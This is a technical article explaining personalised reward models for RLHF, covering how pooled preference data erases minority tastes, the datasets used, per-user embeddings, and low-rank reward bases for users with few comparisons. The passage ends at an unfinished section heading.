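# Personalised reward models: conditioning on the user, the shortage of data per person, and the need for stable behaviour

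## What a reward model learns when people disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, or to choose the highest-scoring of several responses. Most reward models score a response the same way regardless of who asked, so a surgeon and a ten-year-old who type the same medical question get answers picked by the same standard. A personalised reward model, also called a user-conditioned reward model, takes in information about the user as well, so it can give the same response a high score for the surgeon and a low score for the child.

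A reward model's scores come from people's choices. A person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the one they prefer; the two responses and the pick form a preference pair. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary the labellers would pick. They then trained the model that writes the summaries, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error to raise a reward, in this case the reward model's score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only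 learned to imitate human summaries.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

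A gap of 0 between two responses' scores means an even chance that either is chosen, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps affect the fit. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0.

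The policy then trains on the score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had trained on. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*). When β is small, the score has more influence than the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but the same formula defines a reward implicit in the policy, so the results below apply to it too.

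### Pooling the choices of 100 people

Suppose 100 users see the same short answer and the same long answer to one question, and 60 of them prefer the short one. Standard training pools the 100 pairs and ignores who made which choice. Call the score gap in favour of the short answer d. Training picks the d that maximises

60 · ln σ(d) + 40 · ln(1 − σ(d))

and the maximum falls where σ(d) = 0.6. The fitted gap is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Li and colleagues prove the general version: on any pair in the training data, the pooled model's predicted preference equals the share of users who voted that way. The result is exact when the reward model can represent any scores at all and each response appears in only one comparison. A real network shares its parameters across all its prompts and comes out with an approximation.

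Li and colleagues describe this as majority voting, but that treats two steps as one. The score still reflects the 60/40 split. The minority's preference is lost when a policy maximises the score, because the short answer scores higher and so the policy writes short answers for all 100 users. The penalty softens this, but only slightly when its weight, β, is small. If the starting model wrote short and long answers equally often, the trained policy's odds of writing a short one are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. These odds match the 60/40 split at β = 1 but rise to about 58 to 1 at β = 0.1.

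The forty people who now get the answer they did not want are also those whose preferences the model predicts least accurately. If each user's preference is firm, the pooled prediction of 0.6 misses the majority's true value of 1 by 0.4 and the minority's true value of 0 by 0.6. With a 90/10 split, the errors become 0.1 and 0.9. Li and colleagues also show that the smaller group always has the larger error, and that its error grows as the majority grows.

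Pooling can also produce a result that suits nobody. Poddar and colleagues simulated a maze in which two groups of users wanted an agent to reach different goals. The pooled reward averaged the two goals, and the policy trained on it settled on a wrong one. When users split evenly between two responses, the reward model fits no difference in reward between them, so it can't predict which one a user will choose. On a test set with two simulated users who disagreed about every pair, Poddar and colleagues' pooled model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, about the same as chance.

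### Why people disagree

We can't tell from a reward gap of 0.41 how it arose. The same gap would result if 60 people firmly preferred brevity and 40 firmly preferred detail, if 100 identical people each wavered and picked the short answer six times in ten, or if 40 of the 100 got a factual question wrong.

People often contradict their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier judgements hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Someone who picks their favoured response with probability p repeats their choice with probability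 p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. So even a perfect model of these people's tendencies would predict at most about 80% of their individual choices. This limit is rough, because the sample is small and the calculation assumes the two sessions were independent.

Disagreement between people reflects both this noise and real differences. Stiennon and colleagues found that the researchers on the project agreed with one another on 73% of summary comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, reports about 60% agreement among its own authors when they picked the best of four texts, where chance would give 25%. All these people shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. Since a person may agree with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, a good part of this disagreement could be noise, although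 the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

People also have lasting differences in taste and values. The best evidence is a survey of 15,000 people in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each, some of which were selected to lean secular or traditional, or towards self-expression or security. In every country, preferences varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers clustered towards the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This also affects reward models, because the responses in a preference pair usually come from such models. In 60% to 80% of cases,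 a set of four sampled responses contained no traditional one or no security-minded one. People cannot choose an answer they are not offered, so a dataset may show little disagreement because its options were too alike.

Some disagreements are over questions with a right answer, and on these a policy should follow the majority, provided the majority is right. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contrasts asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. Its participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. Their average rating for whether a model should reflect their own values was 54, and the ratings varied widely. If 40 people in 100 prefer the response that names the wrong capital, pooling everyone's preferences helps those 40, because the majority outvotes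 their errors. A reward model that learned each person's errors as that person's taste would favour responses that repeat those errors. Li and colleagues accept the assumption of one shared preference for topics such as factuality and safety, but object to it for matters such as style.

A single choice is often not enough to tell why someone made it. If a person picks a short, wrong answer over a long, correct one, a preference for brevity and a factual mistake explain the choice equally well.

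### Adding the user to the score

The formal change is small. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write it as a step from r(x, y) to r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. Each preference pair now carries a label for the person who made the choice, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies within each person:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y₁, u) − r(x, y₂, u))

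If 60 of the same 100 users lean towards short answers, 40 lean towards long ones, and each follows their own leaning 80% of the time, a model with access to u can fit a gap of +1.39 for the first group and −1.39 for the second. In the pooled data, 56 votes in 100 go to the short answer, so the pooled model fits a gap of 0.24 for everyone.

The variable u can be an arbitrary ID, a few of the person's past choices, or a description in words. Li and colleagues use an ID and attach a learned vector to it. In each case, one can split the reward into a population term, which all users share, and a per-user term, which holds one person's departure from it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) builds this split into its model. Setting every per-user term to zero gives a single reward model for everybody, so the difference in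 accuracy with and without these terms measures what personalisation added.

Personalised reward models are difficult to train because each person supplies little data. Stiennon and colleagues had tens of thousands of comparisons for one shared reward model, whereas the median participant in PRISM, the dataset of Kirk and colleagues, supplied 19. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Adapts to Any* that a separate model for each user overfits that user's few comparisons, while one shared model fails to capture individual preferences. Most methods therefore learn some parts of the model from everyone's data and a small part from each person's. Researchers test these methods on seen users, whose pairs helped to train the shared parts, and on unseen users, who supply a few choices after that training. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of pairs kept out of training on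 which the model predicts the user's choice.

Giving the policy information about the user is much easier than training a user-conditioned reward model. A chatbot with a memory feature puts facts about the user into the prompt, and the policy tailors its answer to them, but nothing checks whether the user likes answers tailored this way. A user-conditioned reward model learns the user's preferences from their choices, and a developer can then use it to train the policy or to pick among responses.

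*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers written with and without access to the user's stored memories. When models were told to use memories where relevant, users preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest a tie. When models were told to use as much personal context as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Preferences also depended on which model wrote the answers. Under the first instruction, users preferred the memory version from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but clearly disliked it from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers selected pairs in which memory substantially changed the answer, so these figures do not describe the average query.

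### The datasets

Most of the evidence on personalised reward models comes from six datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. Researchers convert these ratings into preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, in which annotators choose one response out of four. To avoid the sameness they had found, they opened each conversation with one default response from Llama and three responses that a model had generated together after being prompted to make them differ. One choice among four can yield three pairs, which is why Eldagla and colleagues report a median of 225 pairs per person for the 200 English-language annotators they kept, each of whom had at least 50 usable pairs. Reddit TL;DR is the summary data from Stiennon and colleagues, with labeller IDs. *LoRe* (2025),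 by Bose, Xiong and colleagues, uses the 40 labellers with at least 50 annotations.

The other three simulate their users. Poddar and colleagues made UltraFeedback-P from an existing dataset of responses scored on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each "user" always prefers the response with the higher score on one quality, and they removed pairs on which all users agreed. P-SOUPS comes from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 chose between responses while following one of six instructions, such as preferring what a primary-school pupil could understand. In *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), a user is a random weighting of ten existing reward models, applied to eight responses for each of 10,402 prompts. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that such users closely resemble people.

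Simulated users are always consistent, and they disagree with each other more than real users do. Dong and colleagues found that at least one user disagreed with the others on every pair in P-SOUPS and 87% of pairs in PersonalLLM, both of which simulate their users, compared with 49% of pairs among the five busiest labellers of Reddit TL;DR. Each of those five agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves little for a personalised model to improve.

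An experiment on a preference dataset may not use the choices people actually made. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o played PRISM participants and made choices based on their profiles. In one experiment on Reddit TL;DR, Li and colleagues replaced the labellers' real choices with a rule that some labellers always prefer the longer summary and the others always prefer the shorter. The table describes the datasets in their usual form.

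| Dataset | Who makes the choices | Users | Pairs per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people | 1,500 | Median 19 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | Real people | 3,603 | Median 67 comparisons, each among four responses |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real people (hired labellers) | 40 in *LoRe* | About 4,000 on average |
| UltraFeedback-P | Simulated: one quality score per user | 2 or 4 | About 4,000 (2 users) or 7,500 (4 users) |
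| P-SOUPS | Simulated: GPT-4 under an instruction | 6 | About 9,000 |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated: weighted mix of 10 reward models | No fixed number; 2,000 in *LoRe* | In *LoRe*, 45 for seen users and 9 for unseen users |

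## A learned vector for each user ID

The simplest choice for u is an arbitrary ID. Training must then store what it learns about each person in a separate reward model, in the weights of a shared model that reads the ID as part of the prompt, or in a vector (a list of numbers) for that ID.

### From separate models to a table of vectors

Training a separate reward model for each user requires no new technique. Dong and colleagues train each model on one user's pairs and note that this would in theory give the best possible personalisation if every user supplied enough data. Users rarely supply that much. The model has to learn from one person's choices both how that person differs from others and what everyone agrees on, for instance that a summary should match the post it summarises. Storage is a smaller problem. A model with seven billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per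 parameter, so full copies for the 1,500 participants in PRISM would fill 21 terabytes. Small add-on modules would take less space, but there would still be too few comparisons from each user.

A shared model can learn the common part from everyone's pairs. To make its output depend on the user, a developer can write the ID at the start of the prompt and train as usual. The choice of ID can affect accuracy. In *UserIdentifier*, Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) put a fixed string in front of each user's texts and trained a classifier to predict each text's sentiment. On film reviews by 1,012 IMDB users, accuracy rose from 45.1% with no identifier to 50.1% with consecutive numbers and 52.5% with ten random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The researchers suggest that random tokens did better because numbers share digits, while random strings from a vocabulary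 of 47,400 tokens rarely overlap.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *You Are What You Annotate*. When they joined the ID to the text on a different sentiment dataset, one standard model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. They did not try random strings as IDs, so overlapping IDs may be part of the reason.

Deng and colleagues had success with a table that holds one vector for each annotator, the person who labels texts as hateful, funny or sad. Language-processing researchers developed this design because annotators disagree, before Li and colleagues brought it to RLHF. The vectors usually start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) adds the annotator's vector to the vector for the text and passes the sum to a classifier. *Corpus Considerations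 for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) appends the annotator's vector to the text as an extra token. This method beat a more resource-intensive design, which gives each annotator a separate output layer, on all seven of the paper's datasets.

### P-RLHF

Li and colleagues call their version Personalized-RLHF, or P-RLHF. They number the known users from 1 to m and reserve 0 for anyone unknown. User i's vector, or embedding, is a sum:

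e_i = e₀ + o_i

Here e₀ is the generic embedding that all users share, and o_i is user i's offset from it. This applies the earlier split into a population term and a per-user term to the model's input rather than its score.

A language model first converts each token of a text into a vector. P-RLHF places the user's vector, e_i, in front of those vectors, a technique known as soft prompting. The model processes e_i like extra tokens at the start of the prompt, though they don't correspond to real words. In most of the experiments, e_i fills ten token positions. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used for summaries, has 4,096 numbers per position, so each user's e_i contains 40,960 numbers. In the reward-model version, a final layer turns the network's last internal state into a score. Li and colleagues also describe a smaller alternative that uses a single user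 vector of 4,096 numbers as that final layer.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where user i preferred y₁ to y₂:

−[α · ln σ(r(x, y₁, i) − r(x, y₂, i)) + (1 − α) · ln σ(r(x, y₁, 0) − r(x, y₂, 0))]

Each pair appears in both terms. The first term trains the model to predict the choice given who made it. The second sets the ID to 0, which trains the model to predict the choice for an unknown user. The constant α, usually 0.5, sets the balance between the two terms, and α = 0 gives the ordinary pooled reward model.

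The second term matters because the first cannot determine e₀. Adding any vector to e₀ and subtracting it from every offset leaves each user's sum unchanged, so the first term stays the same. When Li and colleagues set α to 1, accuracy on known users rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy on unknown users swung widely during training.

P-RLHF assigns an unknown user e₀ alone. If the user has supplied a description of themselves, P-RLHF adds that text to the input. Otherwise, the model treats them as a member of the pooled population.

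These accuracies come from the Reddit TL;DR experiment with simulated length preferences, in which seven of the ten labellers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Li and colleagues trained the policy directly and measured the accuracy of its implicit reward. The pooled version predicted 58.9% of all ten labellers' choices but only 25.1% of the minority's. P-RLHF predicted 91.0% overall and 94.4% for the minority. On labellers outside the training data, both methods reached 55%, so the fallback did not reduce accuracy.

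When the policy wrote summaries for the three labellers who preferred short ones, it produced empty text. Li and colleagues count this as correct because an empty summary is best under a rule that shorter is always better, though a real person who likes brevity would presumably disagree. The ten labellers also had 23,299 training pairs between them, over 2,300 each, more than a hundred times what the median PRISM participant supplied.

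The cluster-based variant cuts down the numbers per user. It learns K shared vectors, v₁ to v_K, and builds each user's embedding as a weighted sum:

e_i = w_i1 · v₁ + … + w_iK · v_K

If each user has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, users fall into K clusters, but in general a user can be a mixture of clusters. With K = 10, each user has ten numbers of their own instead of 40,960. On the length experiment, K = 5 matched the full version at 91.1%, but K = 2 reached only 72.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this to too little flexibility. That is puzzling, because two vectors can represent the only two kinds of user in the data. The training procedure may be at fault.

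Li and colleagues also report that the cluster-based variant does best on PRISM, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o played the users and compared 76 responses with those of an ordinary policy. The number that won or tied was 50 with K = 100, 49 with a full vector per user and 47 with K = 10.

### Fifteen choices and 4,096 numbers

A user ID contains no information about the user's preferences. *PerPLM* (2023) makes the same point about random identifier strings, which distinguish writers but don't describe what they write. If two users swapped IDs before training, the result would be the same except for the swapped labels. Everything in a user's vector beyond the shared part must therefore come from that user's preference pairs.

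Suppose the vector has 4,096 numbers and the user has made 15 comparisons. These figures are realistic. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses representations of that size, and its data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, includes 25 labelled pairs for each seen user and 12 for each unseen one. A choice between two responses has two outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit. Fifteen choices therefore supply at most 15 bits, enough to distinguish 32,768 users, but recording just the sign of each number in the vector would take 4,096 bits.

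Noise further reduces how much each choice reveals. If people follow their preference 80% of the time, a choice reveals at most 0.28 bits about that preference. Fifteen choices then reveal at most about 4.2 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 18 kinds of user.

This count does not settle the matter, because large networks often predict well despite having more parameters than training examples. The way the vector fits the data is more telling. Take the alternative in which the user's vector is the final layer, and freeze the rest of the network. The score is then

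r(x, y, u) = w_u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the network's 4,096-number representation of the prompt and response, and w_u is the user's vector. For each training pair, subtract the representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one and call the difference δ. The model fits the choice when w_u · δ is positive. Barring coincidences, 15 differences in a space of 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent, so for any 15 target values some w_u hits them all. Setting each product to 10 puts the predicted probability of every recorded choice above 99.99%. This would work just as well if the user had tossed a coin each time, so perfect accuracy on the training pairs is no evidence that the vector describes anyone's taste.

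Plain gradient descent, the basic training method, starts from a shared vector w₀ and moves it only in the directions of the user's own pairs:

w_u = w₀ + c₁δ₁ + … + c₁₅δ₁₅, with no c below zero

For a new pair with difference δ, the personal part of the predicted gap is c₁(δ₁ · δ) + … + c₁₅(δ₁₅ · δ). Each of the 15 old choices contributes one term, weighted by how similar its pair is to the new one. If the user always picks the shorter answer, and length shows up the same way in every difference, the terms add up to a good prediction. If the new pair has little in common with the old ones, the terms are mostly noise.

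Fifteen choices are enough to measure a trait that the developer already knows to look for. If users prefer the shorter answer 80% of the time, fewer than 1 in 200 will pick the longer answer in most of their 15 choices. Finding the trait is the hard part. Suppose there are 4,096 candidate traits, each of which favours one response in every pair, and only one drives this user's choices. At the same 80% rate, that trait agrees with about 12 of the 15 choices. An irrelevant trait has a 1.8% chance (576/32,768) of agreeing with 12 or more by luck, so about 72 irrelevant traits fit the record at least that well.

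The number of false leads is 768 with 5 choices and a match on at least 4, but practically zero with 100 choices and a match on at least 80. Real representations don't divide into independent traits, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem. Still, they show why researchers try to give each user only a few weights, and why *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) calls for far more shared parameters than individual ones.

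Another reason the model does worst on rarely seen users is that their offsets get few updates. A user's offset changes only when one of that user's pairs comes up, so a person with five pairs gets at most ten updates in two passes through the data. The shared parameters change at every step, mostly to suit frequent users, because the loss averages over pairs and not over people. A common way to limit memorising is to penalise large vectors, as *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators* does in its loss. But a penalty strong enough to stop the model from memorising five pairs also keeps that user's offset near zero, so the model treats the person as average.

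Experiments on annotators fit this account. Sarumi and colleagues varied the number of labels per annotator across their datasets and found that it correlated with the gain from modelling annotators, with a coefficient of 0.47. On most datasets the gain levelled off after a couple of hundred labels.

Results on annotators may still overstate how much ID vectors can help a reward model. In the sentiment data of Deng and colleagues, annotators had labelled 41 texts each on average, and accuracy rose from 47.1% to 62.9% when the model received an average of the annotator's labels on other texts. That average shows only how often the annotator uses each label, which can reveal a habit of calling most things negative. A similar habit doesn't help predict which of two responses a user prefers, because scoring everything low lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

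*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested an ID table on a version of UltraFeedback-P with 10,000 simulated users. With two kinds of user and 8 preference pairs per user, the table predicted 61.5% of choices and a pooled model predicted 61.8%. With four kinds and 16 pairs per user, the table predicted 57.2% and the pooled model 56.2%. Models given each user's true group and labels for every pair reached 64.5% with two groups and 61.5% with four, so in the four-group case the table missed most of the possible improvement over the pooled model.

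### Users who judge different pairs

Designers of recommender systems faced this shortage long before language models. A film service has a few ratings from each customer and tries to predict the rest. The standard method is collaborative filtering, which assumes that people with similar histories have similar tastes and predicts one person's missing ratings from the ratings of others.

The method works best when several people judge the same pairs of responses. If two people choose differently on the same pair, the cause must be a difference between them or noise, whereas if they judge different pairs, a surprising choice could equally mean that the model has scored the responses wrongly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* arranges the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and it assumes that several users have judged each prompt. A popular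 film has thousands of ratings, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's response. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two of them can have judged the same pair.

In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, users drew their pairs at random from a common pool of 25,993. Two users with 16 pairs each have about a 1% chance of sharing any. But because there are 10,000 users, each shares a pair with about a hundred others and is linked through them to more. CoPL uses these links by building a network of users and responses, joined by likes and dislikes. It repeatedly updates each user's vector from the responses they judged, and each response's vector from the users who judged it. With four kinds of user, this raised accuracy to 62.6%. When Choi and colleagues went back to freely learned vectors and kept the rest of the design, accuracy dropped to 56.8%, close to the pooled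 model's. The gain depends on a common pool of pairs, which ordinary chatbot use does not create.

### New users

A user who arrives after training has no learned vector of their own. This is the cold-start problem, which recommender systems also face with new customers. Dong and colleagues note that fine-tuned reward models, including P-RLHF's, have no built-in way to handle it. In annotator research, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports negligible gains from annotator IDs when the test annotators are new, as expected for IDs the model has never seen. Mireshghallah and colleagues left the identifier off for new IMDB users and got 50.4%, against 50.9% for a model trained without identifiers.

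Once a new user has made a few choices, a developer can freeze the shared parameters and fit a new vector, but the shortage of data per person is again a problem. Choi and colleagues tried this within CoPL on new users with 16 pairs each and reached 59.2% accuracy. They reached 61.6% by averaging the vectors of existing users who had liked the same responses, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices matched the new user's. This method again requires new users to judge pairs from the common pool. Dong and colleagues tried a cruder method, giving each new PersonalLLM user the reward model of the most similar existing user, but it was only marginally more accurate than the pooled model.

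## Describing users as mixtures of shared reward functions

Fifteen choices are enough to narrow down a handful of numbers, but not 4,096. Several methods therefore use the same small set of reward functions, called a reward basis, for all users and vary only the weights between users. If one function scores brevity and another scores warmth, two weights describe a user's taste. These methods learn the functions from everyone's pooled preference pairs, so each person's few pairs only have to be enough to estimate that person's weights.

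### A few weights per user

Let e(x, y) be the list of D numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and a response. The basis V is a table with D rows and K columns, one column per reward function, and user u has K weights, written w_u. The reward is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · w_u = w_u1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

where φ_k(x, y) is e(x, y) multiplied by the k-th column of V. The user's full vector, V · w_u, still has D numbers, but it can only be a mixture of V's K columns. Such a model is called low-rank. In *LoRe*, D is 4,096. With ten functions and 1,000 users, V holds 40,960 numbers and the users' weights another 10,000, compared with 4.1 million for a free vector per user.

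Here the score is just a weighted sum of the shared reward functions. The cluster-based variant of P-RLHF also mixes shared vectors, but it feeds the mixture into the network, which can then transform it in complicated ways. Three groups published the weighted-sum design at about the same time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* calls the functions reward features, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* calls its version PReF.

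Training begins by fitting V and the weights together so that the seen users' recorded choices are as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Unlike P-RLHF, *LoRe* averages the loss within each user first, so a user with five pairs counts as much as one with 500.

This search is harder than ordinary reward-model training because it multiplies two unknowns, V and w_u, and can settle on a poor solution. PReF makes an initial guess by applying singular value decomposition to its table of users and pairs. This standard method finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. PReF then refines the guess by maximum likelihood. Without this initial guess, accuracy varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

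When a new user arrives, the developer holds V fixed. Each pair of responses the user has compared then reduces to K known numbers, the differences between the two responses' scores on the K reward functions, so fitting the user's weights is logistic regression with K unknowns. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

K, the number of shared functions, must be large enough to capture how people differ, but if it is too large, the result is close to a separate model for each user. PReF gained little beyond six functions when each new user supplied 40 pairs, and *LoRe* picks K from a range of 2 to 50 by testing on held-out data.

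### Seven choices and two weights

Suppose the basis has two functions, brevity and warmth, and a new user makes seven comparisons. In four, the responses are equally warm but one response scores a point higher on brevity, and the user picks it three times. In the other three, the responses are equally brief but one scores a point higher on warmth, and the user picks it once.

No comparison varies both qualities, so the two weights can be fitted separately. The brevity weight must satisfy σ(w₁) = 3/4, which gives w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The warmth weight must satisfy σ(w₂) = 1/3, which gives w₂ = ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The model can now predict choices of a kind that the user has never made:

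| New pair, one point apart on each quality that differs | Reward gap | Predicted chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and cool, or long and warm | 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79 | 86% |
| Brief and warm, or long and cool | 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41 | 60% |

A single choice can change these predictions a lot. If the user had picked the briefer response twice instead of three times, the brevity weight would be 0 and the 60% would fall to 33%. If the user had picked it all four times, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, and the model would predict a 100% chance that this person prefers the briefer of two equally warm responses. PReF prevents this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the weights. With a penalty of w₁²/2, four picks out of four give a weight of 1.04 and lower that predicted chance to 74%.

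### Can a weight be negative?

The example needs a negative weight because this user mildly dislikes warmth. PReF and the reward-feature model allow negative weights, but *LoRe* requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. With the same two functions, its best fit for this user would put all the weight on brevity. It would then predict a 50% chance that the user picks the warmer of two equally brief answers.

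Requiring non-negative weights is most restrictive when there is only one function. A positive weight scales the gaps between scores but never changes which response scores higher, and a weight of zero makes the user indifferent between all responses. The model therefore cannot fit two people who disagree about every pair. If the weights must also sum to one, the only possible weight is 1, and the model is the ordinary pooled reward model. If negative weights are allowed, one function can fit both people, with a weight of +1 for one and −1 for the other.

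A larger basis removes the problem. If it contains both warmth and its opposite, coolness, a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has a net warmth weight of −0.6. In general, K + 1 functions with restricted weights can represent the same users as K functions with free weights, provided there is a limit to how strong users' tastes are. With K = 2, for instance, the three functions can be placed at the corners of a triangle large enough to contain every user. The restriction therefore barely worsens the fit for users in the training data. A new user whose taste lies outside the triangle is assigned the best-fitting point within it.

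### The functions have no fixed meaning

The names "brevity" and "warmth" are a convenience, because training does not determine the individual functions. If we replace them with s = brevity + warmth and d = brevity − warmth, the weights of the user from the example change from 1.10 and −0.69 to 0.205 on s and 0.895 on d, and every response gets exactly the same score as before. The same works for any K: for every invertible matrix R, the basis V · R⁻¹ with weights R · w_u gives the same rewards as V with w_u, so the two cannot be distinguished with any number of preference pairs.

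PReF's penalty discourages very large weights, but rotating the basis and the weights together leaves the penalty unchanged. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out many alternative bases, but not all of them. With three reward functions, for example, a larger triangle around the same users fits equally well.

This doesn't affect predictions, but it matters to anyone who wants to read a user's weights or compare them between two trained models. To address it, PReF's researchers picked out the directions that explained most of the variation in scores, then asked GPT-4 to label each from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits they had given their simulated users. With real users, there is no such list of traits to check the labels against. A developer who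 needs a function with a known meaning has to add it by hand, which *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* suggests for agreed measures such as safety and factuality.

### Ideal points

A weight on length can represent someone who wants answers as short as possible or as long as possible, but not someone who wants about 300 words. The ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, can represent that person. It assumes that each person has a favourite point in some space of responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models each user's ideal point as a weighted average of K shared prototypes. Each user has their own weights, which are non-negative and sum to one.

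This looks like a different model but is closely related. Let L be a response's length and a the user's ideal length. The score is

−(L − a)² = −L² + 2aL − a²

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves a population term, −L², which all users share, and a per-user term, 2aL, in which the user's own number multiplies a shared function. The same expansion works in many dimensions. A reward basis can therefore represent moderate tastes too, as long as one of its functions has the right curvature. *PAL* also has a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, and *LoRe* shows that this version is a special case of a shared basis.

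Prototypes have the same limitation as restricted weights. If the prototypes are at 100 and 300 words, the model treats a user who wants 500 words as someone who wants 300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not generalise to users outside the region the prototypes span, and suggest updating the prototypes as new users arrive.

### Better questions and better starting points

Since a new user will answer only a few questions, it helps to ask informative ones. PReF looks for the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given what the user's weights might still be. Let δ be the list of K differences between two responses. PReF picks the pair with the largest value of δᵀH⁻¹δ, where

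H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the model's predicted probability for each, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H measures how much the answers so far have revealed in each direction. With β = 1 and only the four brevity questions from the example, the uncertainty is 0.52 for a one-point difference in brevity and still 1 for a one-point difference in warmth. The next question should therefore contrast a warm answer with a cool one. PReF then generates two responses that differ in the chosen direction. In its tests, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

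Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, improves the starting point for fitting a user's weights. It splits each seen user's pairs into two sets. An inner loop starts from common weights w₀ and takes a few steps to fit the first set. An outer loop then tests the adapted weights on the second set and adjusts w₀ and the basis so that the same few steps would have worked better. This prepares the model for new users, whose weights are fitted in the same way.

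After only a few steps, the weights are still near the starting point w₀, which acts as a guess about people in general. The starting point would not matter with unlimited steps, because logistic regression leads to the same optimum from anywhere. Suppose w₀ is 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth. One step of size 0.5 on the seven choices gives weights of 0.50 and 0.40. The model still predicts a 60% chance that this user will pick the warmer of two equally brief answers, although the user did so only once in three. Staying close to w₀ in this way is sensible if most people like warmth.

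Cai and colleagues also give extra weight in the outer loop to users whose second set the model predicts badly, so that training doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes. But the model can also predict badly because a user chooses inconsistently, and giving that user extra weight teaches it nothing. Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on personalised preference datasets.

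### Shared adapters

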